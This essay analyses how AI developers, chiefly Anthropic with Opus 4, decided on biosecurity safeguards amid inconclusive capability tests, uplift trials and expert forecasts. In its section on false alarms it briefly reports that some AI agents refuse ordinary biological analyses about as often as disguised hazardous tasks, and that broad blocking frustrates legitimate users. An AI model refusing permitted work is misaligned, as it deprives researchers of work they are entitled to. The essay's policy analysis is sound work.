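In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic said the policy also required them for any model that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below that level.

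Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it under the older safeguards. These were some of the results for the two models:

| Test | Thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons questions | Concern at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| First virology task for agents | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task for agents | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
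| Weapons-planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

The two models scored the same on the weapons questions. They differed mainly in their results on the agent tasks and in the trial with people, and in the judgement of outside experts who questioned them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some of these experts found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. In this case, the decision about which model got the stronger safeguards depended more on tests of success than on the knowledge questions.

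None of the results was conclusive. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one agent task and scored between the two thresholds on the other. Both scores were the best of five attempts, which overstates the model's usefulness if a real user couldn't tell which attempt was right. For that reason, Anthropic preferred the average score on a separate set of biology questions.

In the planning trial, Opus 4's result was below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8 times the control score, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out danger. This was sensible, because each group had only eight to ten people, and the same result would have exceeded the limit if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The trial was also a poor test for ruling danger in, since the level for significant risk was out of reach if scores were capped at 100%.

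Ho and Berg reviewed the decision for Epoch AI a few weeks later. They concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because the tests barely covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out. Anthropic also treated the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because its models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed, because the best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room to distinguish better models from worse ones.

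Active Site's trial later found that models of about the same age gave novices no large benefit. But the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit, and Anthropic didn't have the result in May 2025, so it doesn't make the decision a mistake.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Ho and Berg's two conclusions are consistent if a missed danger would cost far more than unnecessary safeguards. Let $C$ be the cost of the safeguards and $L$ the loss if a dangerous model goes without them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having whenever the chance $p$ that the model is dangerous satisfies

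$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, so that safeguards are worth having when the risk is above 1%. In the invented example, every model then needs safeguards unless it fails the knowledge test. The goal-achievement test can't change the decision, because even a model that fails it poses a 3.4% risk.

For a much more expensive measure, such as halting development, the loss might be only four times the cost, so the measure is worth taking only if the risk is above 25%. The knowledge test can't change this decision, because even a pass puts the risk at only 15%. Only a pass on the goal-achievement test would justify a halt.

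The answer therefore depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. If a model fails a knowledge test despite good elicitation, that result is the more useful one for deciding whether the model can go without the less burdensome safeguards. Evidence that a model succeeds at goals should carry more weight in decisions about safeguards that would greatly burden a developer or its users.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the loss from a missed danger. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean an extra 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters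 who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

With that figure, the expected loss in the invented example would be about $15 billion a year for a model that passed the knowledge test and about $300 million a year for one that failed. Both amounts are probably higher than the loss a single developer could prevent with safeguards, because an attacker might switch to another company's model and safeguards don't stop everyone.

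Experts do expect safeguards to help if others adopt them too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That second estimate fell to 0.4% with two protections in place: AI companies would keep leading models closed and guard them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the law would require companies that sell DNA to screen customers and orders.

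A false alarm mostly harms users and the developer's budget. The safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers that screened requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and add moderately to its computing costs. It could reduce the harm to researchers by exempting vetted users from some of the blocking.

A broader block stops more legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Blocking legitimate work doesn't guarantee protection, because some AI agents refuse ordinary biological analyses at least as often as hazardous tasks disguised as research.

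### Evidence for more expensive measures

Anthropic (2026) says that it applied the Level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that its uncertainty about the danger left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It places biology in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high.

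Some researchers predicted this problem in 2024. They noticed that whenever a model passed a test, developers wrote a harder one. They feared that models would pass every available test and decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly action. They wanted evaluators to work backwards from a result that nearly everyone would accept as proof of danger.

Their suggested test would give non-experts $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. Participants would have to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a method, buying equipment and getting past suppliers' checks. Half would have AI, and the other half would have only the internet. This would cover several obstacles that Active Site's trial removed, but it would be expensive, and people would still disagree about whether a 5% success rate was alarming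 enough. If both groups did well, the result would be frightening but no reason to restrict AI.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) also ask for stronger evidence, but they put the burden of proof on those who say AI is dangerous. They want a clear account of how a model would lead to harm, and a sound test of that account. The test should compare the model with what people can already find on the internet, and cover every step of an attack, including materials, laboratory work and release. They judged that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but called it irresponsible to dismiss future risk.

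Peppin and colleagues are clearly right to demand a comparison. One early study concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two later studies, of 45 and 100 people, included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from AI. But Peppin and colleagues rely too heavily on these null results. Small studies often miss real effects, so a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that a model adds nothing.

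Their argument about the whole chain is right about the absolute risk but can mislead about how much a model adds. If someone has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of completing everything after that, the overall chance of success is 0.2%. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%, which is still small because of the later obstacles but is four times as high as before.

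SecureBio ranks the available evidence. Arguments from first principles take the fewest resources to produce and are the weakest. Tests of the model rank above them, followed by uplift studies with people, and finally real incidents and near misses. SecureBio leaves demonstrations, such as a single alarming chat transcript, out of the ranking because it sees them mainly as a way to present other evidence.

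The ranking works better for showing that a danger exists than for showing that it doesn't. A large uplift study that found a clear benefit would be more convincing than any knowledge test. But a study that finds nothing may have been too small, or have used the wrong participants or tasks. SecureBio acknowledges that people might read such a result as "no risk" when the design couldn't have detected the risk. A model's clear failure on a well-run knowledge test could then be more reassuring than a null result from an expensive trial.

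Even incidents can be hard to interpret, since investigators must work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case fits SecureBio's guess that the first offenders will be people who could almost do the work already, but it doesn't show how much the models helped them.

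In computer security, evaluators can come close to following Apollo Research's advice to test a dangerous ability directly, by having a model attack a realistic copy of a network. They can therefore reasonably expect rule-in evidence before taking expensive measures. In biology, nobody should run the direct test, so evaluators have to use indirect ones.

### Waiting while models change

SecureBio complains that people who dismiss the quicker tests rarely consider the risks of waiting for better evidence before adding safeguards. Models can also improve faster than experts expect. Most of the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

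The median expert had also said that this result would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet in a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, after o3 had passed that mark, the median forecast for a similar kind of outbreak was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters found a high knowledge score less alarming once a model had achieved it.

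Forecasters didn't react strongly to better evidence either. When those in the later survey learned that models had not clearly helped novices in Active Site's trial, their median forecast fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their forecast. A developer who had waited from May 2025 until the trial's results came out in February 2026 would have gained little certainty about the risk, and newer models would already have replaced the ones tested.

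The value of waiting also depends on the trial's result. As one reader of SecureBio's post pointed out, if a study shows that one model gives dangerous help, more capable successors presumably do too. A null result may not hold for the next model, which may be more capable. Trials are therefore more useful for justifying new safeguards than for removing old ones.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the stronger safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them. That is reasonable under uncertainty, but evidence for removing safeguards is hard to get once models pass most of the quick tests. Developers can more easily narrow what they block, or exempt more vetted users, as they learn which requests are harmless.
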